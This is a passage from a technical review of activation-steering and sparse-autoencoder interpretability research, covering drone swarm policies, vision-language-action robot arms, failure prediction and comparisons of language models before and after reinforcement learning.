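*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionary edits over whole episodes on an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its method, CLAE, trains a second policy to choose the edits.

The group's earlier study, *Latent Activation Editing*, had given it reason to look for something better than a fixed edit. Steering with SAE features reduced collisions only to 2,896, and the results varied greatly with the dictionary's settings and the choice of features. The most successful method replaced activations with a prediction of their values ten steps later on the way to a crash, which made the drones more cautious. Predicting 30 steps ahead produced 60,547 collisions, more than ten times as many as with no edit.

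#### The agent, the dictionary and the editor

Eight simulated quadrotors fly to their goals in a room 10 metres long, wide and high, with cylindrical obstacles. Each receives its own state and goal, the relative states of its two nearest neighbours and a 3-by-3 grid of distances to obstacles. The same policy, with its weights frozen throughout, controls every quadrotor by setting the thrust of its four rotors.

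Das and colleagues trained an SAE on the first activation that combines all this information, a vector of 30 numbers. For each target behaviour, they split the recorded trajectories into several parts and calculated the correlation ρ between each feature and a measure of the behaviour in every part. A feature's score is

score = average of |ρ| − standard deviation of |ρ|

A feature with correlations of 0.6 in all three parts scores 0.6, while one with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 scores about 0.36. The formula therefore favours stable relationships, but it ignores the sign of each correlation, so a feature with 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6 would also score 0.6.

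At every step, the editor sets a scale m between 0.5 and 10 and an offset c between −0.1 and 0.1 separately for each selected feature and each robot. It multiplies the feature's strength by m and adds c. The edited code then passes through the decoder, and the frozen layers calculate the thrusts from the decoder's output, without the reconstruction error. The editor is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines success at the new task with a large penalty for crashes. Its inputs are the selected features, its previous edit and information about the task.

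Das and colleagues trained a separate editor for each of three tasks:

- *Velocity tracking*: each robot follows a prescribed velocity on its way to its goal.
- *Formation*: two groups of four robots each keep to a square with sides of 0.5 metres.
- *Camera avoidance*: robots avoid the fields of view of three cameras, which the original policy never encountered in training.

#### Results against the baselines

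All methods were tested on the same 1,000 configurations for each task. Two baselines use simpler edits to the same activation: one adds a constant amount of a single SAE feature's direction, and the other makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's output to a target value. *Residual action* learns a correction to the thrusts, with the same observations, reward and amount of training as CLAE. The two *diffusion* baselines use a different policy, which was trained to imitate the original and generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. One of them steers that policy by choosing the starting noise.

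| Method | Velocity error (m/s) | Episodes with a collision | Robots that succeed | Formation error | Episodes with a collision | Robots that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.322 | 1.0% | 88.8% | 0.280 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Diffusion, unsteered | 0.340 | 52.0% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 20.4% | 79.3% |
| Diffusion, steered | 0.298 | 81.3% | 47.6% | 0.241 | 29.8% | 68.2% |
| Residual action | 0.269 | 12.3% | 0.1% | 0.247 | 5.4% | 94.4% |
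| Constant SAE edit | 0.305 | 1.0% | 88.2% | 0.466 | 77.7% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.294 | 1.0% | 83.6% | 0.315 | 4.2% | 97.2% |
| Scaling only (c = 0) | 0.318 | 1.2% | 86.1% | 0.276 | 0.8% | 98.9% |
| Offsets only (m = 1) | 0.129 | 19.4% | 85.7% | 0.096 | 23.6% | 81.4% |
| CLAE | 0.085 | 1.3% | 89.9% | 0.086 | 1.5% | 99.4% |

The formation error is the average relative deviation of the distances within each group from those of the target square. A robot succeeds if it ends within 0.8 metres of its goal without a collision.

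CLAE reduced both errors by about 70% with few extra collisions. The paper defines velocity error as an average over three axes, but its per-axis figures average 0.194 for the original policy and 0.057 for CLAE. That makes the improvement 3.4-fold instead of 3.8-fold, which does not change the conclusion.

Residual action is the most informative baseline because, like CLAE and unlike the two simple edits, it learned from return over whole episodes. It improved velocity tracking a little, but almost no robots reached their goals. Learning from return therefore does not fully explain CLAE's results, and where the correction enters the network also seems to matter. The diffusion baselines are weaker comparisons because their policy often collided even without steering.

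Das and colleagues did not test the two simple edits on camera avoidance. These are results for the other main methods, where a sighting is one robot visible to one camera at one time step:

| Method | Sightings per episode | Episodes with a collision | Robots that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 3,597 | 0.9% | 92.4% |
| Diffusion, unsteered | 3,756 | 72.7% | 24.5% |
| Diffusion, steered | 2,614 | 87.6% | 10.1% |
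| Scaling only | 3,453 | 3.0% | 89.7% |
| Offsets only | 1,261 | 54.2% | 35.0% |
| CLAE | 1,151 | 3.5% | 91.2% |

CLAE cut sightings by 68%, but collisions became almost four times as common. If the runs are treated as independent, this increase of 26 episodes per 1,000 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The increase on the formation task, from 5 to 15 episodes, is a little over two standard errors. Das and colleagues say CLAE largely retains the original policy's abilities, which is fair for reaching goals, but someone flying real drones might consider the extra collisions a serious off-target effect.

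In one heavily watched room, CLAE reduced sightings to zero, but some robots stopped short of their goals, a failure that the number of sightings alone would not show.

On all three tasks, offsets produced most of the steering effect, and combining them with scaling prevented most of the extra collisions. The paper doesn't establish why. It also doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so part of the gap between the learned methods could be due to chance differences in training. Testing each editor on 1,000 configurations doesn't measure this variation.

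#### Ablations and hardware

The reconstruction-only test is evidence that the edits caused the improvement. With the SAE inserted but no edits made, the formation error was 0.284, collisions occurred in 0.9% of episodes and 99.0% of robots succeeded, all close to the original policy's results.

Fine-tuning the original policy on the formation reward lowered the error only to 0.199. It also raised collisions to 6.5% of episodes and lowered success to 89.0%. A policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps never learned to fly safely.

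The editor's performance was sensitive to the distribution it drew edits from during training. CLAE uses a beta distribution, which has fixed upper and lower limits. With a normal distribution, 97.4% of episodes contained a collision, and with a normal distribution squeezed into CLAE's limits, every episode did.

The main evidence for using a dictionary comes from an editor that could change all 30 numbers of the activation directly. Its formation error was 0.797, a third of its episodes contained a collision and only 12.7% of its robots succeeded. But unlike CLAE, this editor had neither an SAE nor a restriction to selected features. The restriction alone could have a large effect. In *Latent Activation Editing*, editing only the parts of the activation that describe neighbours and obstacles gave 583 collisions, while also editing the part that describes the robot's own motion gave 67,951.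 Das and colleagues did not report a control with randomly selected SAE features, which would have separated the benefit of a sparse dictionary from the benefit of choosing the right features.

The hardware test used four small Crazyflie quadrotors for the formation task. The original policy, SAE and editor all ran on board 100 times a second, with no further training after the simulation. In the flights shown, the original policy split the group around an obstacle, while CLAE kept the robots together. The paper gives no error or crash figures for these flights, so the test shows that the method can run on a small drone but not how reliably it works. The paper also reports no simulations with more robots or a different kind of room.

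### Control and explanation need separate evidence

An editor rewarded for a result will use whatever features produce it. In the charger robot, the score for moving east is s = x₁ − 3x₂. Each of these edits raises it by 1.8:

- adding 1.8 to "charger far to the east";
- subtracting 0.6 from "wall to the east";
- adding 1 to "charger in the next cell east".

All three give the same probability of moving east. If someone shuffled the labels, the editor would learn the same edits and do equally well, so its success is no evidence that the labels are right.

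The same argument applies to the quadrotors. For small edits, the change in the four thrusts is approximately Mc, where c lists the offsets to the selected features and M has a row for each thrust and a column for each feature. If four of the columns are linearly independent, the right choice of c can produce any small change in the thrusts. Four features picked at random would often meet this condition. However, the limits on c restrict the possible changes. The editor with access to all 30 numbers also failed, which suggests that good edits can be hard to learn even when they exist. Selecting features may therefore make learning easier without explaining how the policy works.

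Camera avoidance is the clearest case. The original policy had never encountered the cameras, so it had no reason to represent them. Das and colleagues selected features that correlated with sideways movement, speed and distance from obstacles, and gave the editor a map of distances to the watched areas. Information about the cameras' locations comes from the editor's input, and the ability to fly comes from the original policy.

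*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a more extreme example, in which agents learned Atari games even though the layers that process the image kept their random starting weights. In Pong, three agents that used only 5, 7 and 11 active neurons scored 14, 18 and 19 out of a possible 21. Good control therefore doesn't require anyone to have found meaningful features first.

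Testing a label requires an edit that was not optimised for the result. If a quadrotor feature is labelled "neighbour close on the left", the experimenter could predict that strengthening it by a fixed, normal amount in open space will make the robot move right. They could then compare the change in thrust with the change when a real neighbour appears on the left. Removing the pawn in chess allows the same kind of comparison. CLAE's edits suit this test poorly because they vary at every step and can multiply a feature's strength by ten.

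A separate experiment could test whether selecting features by correlation helps control the agent. The experimenter would train another editor on the same number of randomly chosen features, with the same reward and amount of training. If that editor did as well as CLAE, the correlations would add nothing. If it did worse, the selected features would be better for controlling the agent, but their labels would still need to be tested separately.

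The two kinds of test can disagree:

| Fixed edit in one state | Edit over whole episodes | Reasonable interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the action as the label predicts | Changes behaviour as intended | Evidence for both the label and the control |
| Changes the action as the label predicts | Has little effect | Later decisions may compensate, or the situation may be rare |
| Does not change the action as predicted | Changes behaviour as intended | The control may be useful, but the label lacks support |

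In the second case, the label may be correct even though the edit is useless for control, because the agent may have another way to detect the concept, as the CoinRun agent did for buzzsaws. To look for a backup, an experimenter can check whether other features that predict the concept become more active after the edit, and then ablate them together.

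## Robot policies that take camera images and instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements of a robot arm.

The most studied models are OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA is a language model with seven billion weights that writes each movement as seven tokens, each standing for one of 256 possible values. π0.5 has a *backbone*, which reads the images and the instruction, and a smaller *action expert*, which starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a series of continuous movements. Most experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

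Both models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, as did the other policies discussed here (LingBot-VLA, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy). None used reinforcement learning, so the results are better evidence about methods than about what a reinforcement learning agent represents. An imitator never has to estimate a return, so it may have no features for the value of a state. It also sees few failures in training, whereas a reinforcement learning agent may fail thousands of times and receive low rewards for it. An imitator can also memorise a small, fixed set of demonstrations, while a reinforcement learning agent keeps producing new episodes.

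### Memorised and general features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both parts of π0.5, and on five layers of OpenVLA. Each dictionary had 100 features active at a time. The π0.5 dictionaries were only as wide as the activations (2,048 features in the backbone) because wider ones had many more dead features.

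At each time step, they averaged the vectors of all tokens into one, because storing every token from their 2,000 real-robot episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes per layer. But about 768 of the tokens are image patches, so a single word contributes only about 0.1% of the average.

The team could interpret 95 of 120 randomly chosen features, although many of these seemed to follow a single demonstration or scene. To separate such *memorised* features from *general* ones, they measured four quantities:

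- the coverage c, which is the share of episodes in which the feature is active;
- the onset count o, which is how often it switches on in an episode where it is active;
- the average strength a;
- the run length ℓ, which is the share of an episode that one unbroken activation lasts.

They then fitted a classifier to 30 features that they had labelled by hand. For LIBERO it was

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ)

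where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. These are the results across the layers of each language or vision-language network:

| Policy and data | Live features | General |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks on real robots) | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied data produce more general features, as the diversity hypothesis predicts. However, the classifier is biased against some general features. One feature is active near the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the task, and seems to represent the arm's home position. It switches on once per episode, so the formula gives it a probability of only 0.27. Even a feature that switched on once in every episode would get about 0.38, unless it was unusually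 strong.

The LIBERO and DROID results are also hard to compare because each dataset has its own formula for classifying features. The DROID formula would give the home-position feature a probability of 0.64, so it would count as general. Some of the difference between 2.6% and 10.8% may therefore come from the classifiers. *Beyond Task Success* adds three measurements to the original four and applies one classifier to all the models it compares on a dataset, which makes the comparison between models fairer.

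Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features results from averaging the tokens and naming features by eye. They trained dictionaries on separate tokens, chose names from a list of concepts by a fixed rule and tested the names on new episodes. In OpenVLA, 28 to 59 features per set of tasks kept a name for a state or a decision in this test. This is stronger evidence that general features exist, but the features that passed were at most 0.4% of the 16,384 in each dictionary. Others may be general without matching any concept on the list, so the result doesn't show whether most features are general or memorised.

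### Steering an arm with one feature

Swann and colleagues tested two general features in closed loop, on three LIBERO tasks each. They added each feature's direction to every token from the tenth time step onwards. One feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Strengthening it made the robot approach the object and hover without picking it up. The other is active while the robot carries an object. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed the basket out of the way.

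These effects fit the labels well, but the paper describes selected runs and gives no success rates or random-feature controls for them. It also reports that many features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect. Swann and colleagues therefore treat a feature's meaning as something to test, since a learned direction may not represent a single concept.

An edit's effect also depends on where it enters the network. Edits along random directions moved the arm most in the first layer of the action expert and not at all in the last layer of the backbone. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* explains that edits to the backbone's last layer have no effect because the action expert reads intermediate results from inside the backbone's layers, and π0.5 discards the backbone's final output.

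Ahmed and colleagues used better controls. They clamped features to 1.5 times their highest recorded strength and measured the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction. In OpenVLA, this share rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For those 12, clamping other features or adding random vectors never raised the share by more than 0.08.

In π0.5, the same edit moved the arm the wrong way. Clamping a feature named "move along +x" lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. Linear probes trained on labels had the same problem, so the dictionary was not the cause. This may be because the action expert repeatedly receives its own unfinished movement as input, and a feature that registers too much movement along +x in that input might cause the network to correct it.

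Ahmed and colleagues' own standard requires the output to change as a feature's name predicts, so the label fails as a description of what the feature does. They say it is still right because it identifies the quantity through which the policy acts, which is reasonable if the label is used only to predict movement. They could produce movement along +x by clamping a feature chosen by its gradient, but that feature was labelled "−x", with low precision, and the edit reduced task success from 100% to zero.

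### Features tied to events

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (May 2026) replaces hand-picked examples with key moments taken from the path of the robot's gripper. An algorithm selects the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to that path, which gives about four to seven moments per episode. The method then groups similar moments within a task, using the camera images, the arm's state and the time, and keeps groups that occur in at least half the episodes. Typical events are an approach, a grasp and a release.

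The method takes each feature's activations from five steps before each moment to five steps after it and compares them with three patterns: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. It subtracts the average first, so a feature whose activation stays constant scores zero. This finds features that change when the gripper closes, for example. It would miss an object slipping if the gripper's path stayed the same.

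The paper first tested the dictionaries by running the robot on reconstructed activations. With π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested, close to the original 96–97%. With OpenVLA, success fell from 68% to zero at layers 0 and 16, 0.2% at layer 24 and 34.8% at layer 31, even though the dictionaries explained at least 91% of the variance. A small error can change which of the 256 values OpenVLA selects. The failed runs usually ended with the arm almost still. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy got no new visual input that might have restarted the arm.

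The next test set single features to zero while keeping the reconstruction error. These are the success rates for three of the layers:

| Features set to zero, one at a time | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | π0.5 action expert, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Best match to events | 48.8% | 96.0% | 15.2% |
| Most active near events | 63.8% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
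| Most active overall | 63.5% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Random live features | 68.7% | 96.3% | 89.3% |

Matching features to events clearly helped to find influential features only in OpenVLA. In the action expert, simply choosing the most active features did more damage than choosing features matched to events.

The influential features were not specific to the task used to select them. In OpenVLA, ablating them lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on that task and 17.3 on a different one. The features may represent a movement that both tasks need, such as reaching, but ablating features that the arm needs for any movement would give the same result.

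The sparse features also had only a small advantage over simpler directions. When all edits to the action expert changed the activation by the same amount, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with an SAE feature and to 79.5% with a *principal component*, one of the directions along which activations vary most, and the confidence intervals overlap. Dictionaries from different seeds shared at most two of their top five features, but ablating each dictionary's own top features always greatly reduced success.

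For these reasons, the paper's warning against assuming clean features is well supported. The paper points out that a robot can complete a task without a general understanding of it, so its network need not contain a separate feature for each part of the task. A label such as "grasp" describes a group of moments, and a feature that changes at those moments may represent something other than grasping.

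Success rates can also miss an edit's effect on continuous movement, so the team measured how high the robot lifted a bowl from 30 new starting states. Multiplying one event-related feature by 1.5 increased the average lift height by 0.9 cm, while multiplying it by 2 increased it by only 0.6 cm. The edit did not increase the height when the robot received an unrelated instruction, so the feature could adjust the movement but not produce it by itself.

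Researchers also look for such features without dictionaries. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study whether linear readouts can separate features relevant to a robot's actions. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, find steering directions from their relation to words. The event-grounded study tested this word-based method on a physical robot. Directions for "red" and "yellow" did not reliably move the arm towards chips of the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random directions. With only ten runs per condition, the test could have missed a small effect.

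### Predicting failure from features

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (October 2026) uses features to predict the outcome of an episode. OpenVLA ran 500 times on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, and succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. The paper averaged the image-token activations in layer 0 and trained a TopK dictionary with 2,048 features, 64 of them active at a time. A logistic classifier then predicted failure from the average feature activity over the last 40 steps.

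They measured accuracy by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5. On 95 test episodes, the sparse features scored 0.81 and the raw activations 0.80. The dictionary's training data included the test episodes, but the classifier's did not.

Results from other comparisons are more mixed. The event-grounded study used *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, and averaged activations over each complete episode. Ahmed and colleagues used only named features, and recorded how long each had been active and how often it switched. Their results date from November 2026.

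| Study and policy | Measure | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, OpenVLA | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Event-grounded study, OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | Balanced accuracy | 0.976 | 0.794 |
| Event-grounded study, OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Balanced accuracy | 0.893 | 0.791 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, π0.5, LIBERO | AUROC | 0.988 | 0.991 |
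| Ahmed and colleagues, π0.5, physical robot with a stove | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Accuracy alone is therefore not a good reason to train a dictionary. Ahmed and colleagues also report half as many false alarms on π0.5 in simulation, but the difference between 3% and 6% of 88 successful episodes is about three episodes.

Sparse features would mainly help by explaining the alarm. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy may be about to close the gripper too early. So far, such explanations are unreliable. A language model given the record of named features identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

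#### Features tied to one task

A classifier can predict failure by detecting that a task is difficult. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for placing a book in a caddy. Ranking all 500 episodes only by their task's success rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70. The classifier's AUROC of 0.68 over the first 80 steps may reflect little more than the task, although its later scores suggest its predictions also reflect the episode's progress. Comparing episodes within each task would separate the effect of the task from that of the episode's progress.

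The same problem affects individual features. For each feature, the study counted the successes among the 30 episodes in which it activated most strongly. Three of the four features most associated with failure had only one success each, but all their top episodes came from the moka-pot task. Thirty random episodes of that task would contain 3.6 successes on average, and with 2,048 features to choose from, a few could have only one by chance.

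Feature 480 is more convincing because its top 30 episodes came from four tasks and included 29 failures. It is often active when the robot stays almost still near the object it should move. But its meaning varies. In another task, it is active while the robot moves a mug towards a microwave. The study calls such features markers of an outcome, not causes of it.

#### Too few failures on physical robots

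On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues had only 11 failures and 8 successes for the stove task, and the 95% confidence interval for the named features' AUROC was 0.44 to 0.95. More episodes alone might not help much, because the median AUROC was still at least 0.86 when they cut the simulated OpenVLA data to a similar number of episodes. A bigger difference was that an operator stopped the physical robot about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65% in simulation. Letting failures continue would give better data, if that is safe.

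### Steering towards success

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (May 2026) tries to improve a policy's success rate by editing its activations, with an SAE method as one of the baselines. COAST records activations from successful and failed episodes and calculates a matrix for each group:

C = R(R + kI)⁻¹

R is the covariance matrix of the group's activations, I is the identity matrix and k is a constant. Along a direction with variance λ, C multiplies the activation by λ/(λ + k), so it keeps directions that vary a lot and weakens the others. COAST then combines the two matrices to keep directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. If a direction has weight u in successes and v in failures, its combined weight is

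w = 1/(1/u + 1/(1 − v) − 1)

With u = 0.9, the result is 0.82 when v = 0.1 and 0.10 when v = 0.9. The policy runs on a mixture of the original activation and this filtered version.

COAST used 15 episodes per task to fit the method and choose its settings. The SAE baseline selected features and added them as a single direction, with the best of four strengths for each task. The dense vector was the difference between average activations in successes and failures. These are the average success rates on new episodes:

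| Tasks and policy | No steering | Dense vector | SAE features | COAST, one filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| Ten MetaWorld tasks, π0.5 | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| Ten MetaWorld tasks, π0-FAST | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% |

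SAE steering raised every average success rate and beat the dense vector in five of the six rows, whereas the dense vector did better in AxBench. COAST beat both methods in every row. Its lead over SAE steering is convincing for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 and MetaWorld, but the gaps of 3 to 6 points in the other rows could easily be due to chance. The paper reports 30 test episodes per task, although nearly all the unsteered success rates for π0.5 are multiples of 1/15, which suggests there were 15.

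The comparison also changes both the operation and the number of directions, because COAST filters many directions while the SAE baseline adds one. Scaling several SAE features separately would be a closer match. The large gains may also depend on the policy being only partly trained. Fully trained models rarely fail on LIBERO and MetaWorld, so the team used early checkpoints to get enough failures. On a physical robot, COAST raised average success over three tasks by about 40 percentage points, but this test had only 15 trials per task and no SAE baseline.

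### From predicting a failure to preventing it

COAST filters activations throughout an episode, without waiting for an alarm. An alarm can help prevent a failure only if it comes early enough and the response to it works. Ahmed and colleagues' alarms for π0.5 came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, and their method has no way to recover from it.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* measured whether warnings came in time by restoring saved simulator states and letting the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. It defined the *point of no return* as the first tested state after which no continuation succeeded. This estimate is rough, because a policy with a 25% chance of success would fail all four attempts 32% of the time. Before this point, the sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

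The threshold for an alarm involves a trade-off:

| Alarm threshold | Successful episodes with a false alarm | Failures with a warning in time | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Suppose each alarm triggers an edit that rescues a share r of the failures with a timely warning and spoils a share h of the successes with a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.7 and the policy's 51.6% success rate, the change in success is

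0.484 × 0.55r − 0.516 × 0.25h ≈ 0.27r − 0.13h

If r and h are both 30%, the success rate rises by about 4 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.5, the same edit adds only about 3 points, because the extra false alarms cause more failures than the extra warnings prevent.

The feature that triggers the alarm may be the wrong one to edit. Feature 480 could be active because the robot has already stalled, in which case setting it to zero would remove the warning without freeing the arm. To test this, an experimenter could restore the simulator to its state at each alarm and continue from there with the edit, with a random edit, and with no edit. The test should include both false and real alarms, because r and h both determine whether the edit is worth using.

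## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a step in a calculation, a message to another player or a call to a software tool. It starts reinforcement learning from a *base model* that has learned to predict a vast amount of text, whereas a chess network or a drone policy usually starts with random weights. Researchers therefore often want to know what reinforcement learning changed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an open debate about whether this training teaches new abilities, since base models catch up with trained ones when given many attempts at each problem.

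A suitable dictionary may also already exist. Google's free Gemma Scope 2 collection has SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 language models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used this collection.

### Three ways to compare checkpoints

If each checkpoint has its own dictionary, researchers have to match the features before they can compare them. Three designs avoid this problem:

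| Design | What the dictionary receives | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed dictionary | Activations from every checkpoint | Which features became stronger or weaker | It may lack features that training creates |
| A crosscoder | Activations from the models before and after training, on the same text | Which features the models share | The design can force features to belong to one model |
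| A ready-made dictionary run over transcripts | Activations of a different model as it reads the agent's text | How the agent's writing changed | It never examines the agent's own activations |

### A fixed dictionary for mathematical training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, as it learned to solve mathematics problems. They trained it mainly with GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and those that score above the group's average become more likely. An attempt earned a reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required tag or box.

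The team saved 13 checkpoints between steps 0 and 600 and trained one TopK dictionary, with 12,288 features and 32 active at a time, on activations from all of them. They then froze the dictionary and measured each feature's *drift*, defined as its average strength at the last checkpoint minus its average strength at step 0.

About ten features accounted for most of the change, and drift was largest in the late layers. The strengthened features were mostly active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, and the weakened ones on things like the people and units in a problem. These labels are somewhat uncertain because the dictionary was trained only on the last token of each prompt, while the labels come from tokens the model wrote afterwards.

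To test whether the strengthened features were *sufficient* to produce the effect of training, the team added their directions to the base model. They scored correct answers with and without the required format:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steering strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
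| Base, steering strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base, steering strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At a strength of 10, steering raised the first measure by 14.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.5 gained by training. The abstract gives the recovered share as around 80%, which doesn't match these figures. Random directions did not produce the same peak. The improvement is almost entirely in formatting. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, too few to tell whether the rise in correct answers from 27.5% to 33.3% is real.

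To test whether features were necessary, the team used a different set. They looked for features related to arithmetic, partly by selecting those that were strongly active in the base model's rare correct solutions. Ablating these features in the trained model lowered accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 20.8% to 11.7% on the harder MATH-500. Ablating a separate set of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points, and ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

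Neither set of features has passed both tests. Holding the arithmetic features at a high strength in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training added in that comparison. The team did not test whether ablating the strengthened formatting features from the trained model makes it stop using the required format. It ablated a different group of formatting features.

Other evidence in the paper suggests that short training mainly brings out what the model can already do. In a related model, the base version's most probable answer was wrong on 29 problems that the trained version got right, but the base version solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Showing a base model a few worked examples raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached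 61.4%, so formatting and prompting probably don't explain the whole gain.

### Features that a fixed dictionary misses

A fixed dictionary can describe new activations only with the features it already has. Suppose a dictionary trained on the base model has two features, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and reinforcement learning gives the model a new feature with direction (0, 0, 1). When the new feature has strength 1, the squared reconstruction error rises by 1, but the activations of the dictionary's two features stay the same, so a table of their drift would show no change.

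The dictionary can also represent a new feature as an increase in an old one. If the new direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the dictionary represents it as an extra 0.6 of its first feature and leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. A researcher who looked only at the feature activations would conclude that training had strengthened an existing feature.

In both cases, the reconstruction error gives a warning. A practical check has four steps:

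1. Measure the share of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained at every checkpoint, on the same inputs.
2. If the share rises, train a new dictionary of the same width and sparsity level on the last checkpoint. If this one has a much lower error there, the fixed dictionary probably lacks some features.
3. Look for the missing features in the inputs whose error rose most, because the average can hide a feature that is rarely active.
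4. Repeat the main analysis with the new dictionary.

A small change in cosine similarity can hide a large change in reconstruction error. In *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that handles images and text, using a dictionary trained before reinforcement learning and then frozen. The cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions fell from 0.987 to 0.971 over 200 steps. The error can be measured as one minus the squared cosine, which is the share of an activation's squared length that lies outside the direction of its reconstruction. By that measure, it more than doubled, from about 2.6% to 5.7%. The team sensibly repeated its analysis with dictionaries trained on later and mixed checkpoints.

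In Du and colleagues' study, the share of variance left unexplained by the dictionary rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%. This is evidence against a large group of new, frequently active features. But a dictionary that leaves half the variance unexplained could miss many features at every checkpoint, and their presence or absence would barely affect the unexplained share. The abstract mentions an artificial benchmark with known new features, but the paper gives no results from it.

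Training on all the checkpoints together lets the dictionary learn features that appear later. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a clear benefit from this during the pretraining of the language model Pythia-160M. A dictionary trained on the final weights of the output layer failed on early checkpoints, while dictionaries trained across checkpoints fitted both early and final ones. Even with joint training, a dictionary may miss a feature that exists only in the last two of 13 equally sampled checkpoints, because the other 11 supply about 85% of the training data. If the dictionary does learn the feature, it will be inactive at step 0 and active later, and the error need not rise.

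Changes in the code are harder to interpret than changes in the error. Chopra ran a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary on a model before and after *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The activations before and after had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the similarity of the feature codes fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the similar activations hide a substantial change in the features. That may be right, but two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of their length, and a small change can push many features across their activation thresholds. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much the code shifts without training.

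### Tracing tool use to one feature

A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several activations at once, can compare two models as well as two layers. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, used crosscoders to compare Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning for tool use. Most of their crosscoders reserved some features for the trained model and some for the base model, and shared the rest. A feature reserved for one model can read from and write to only that model.

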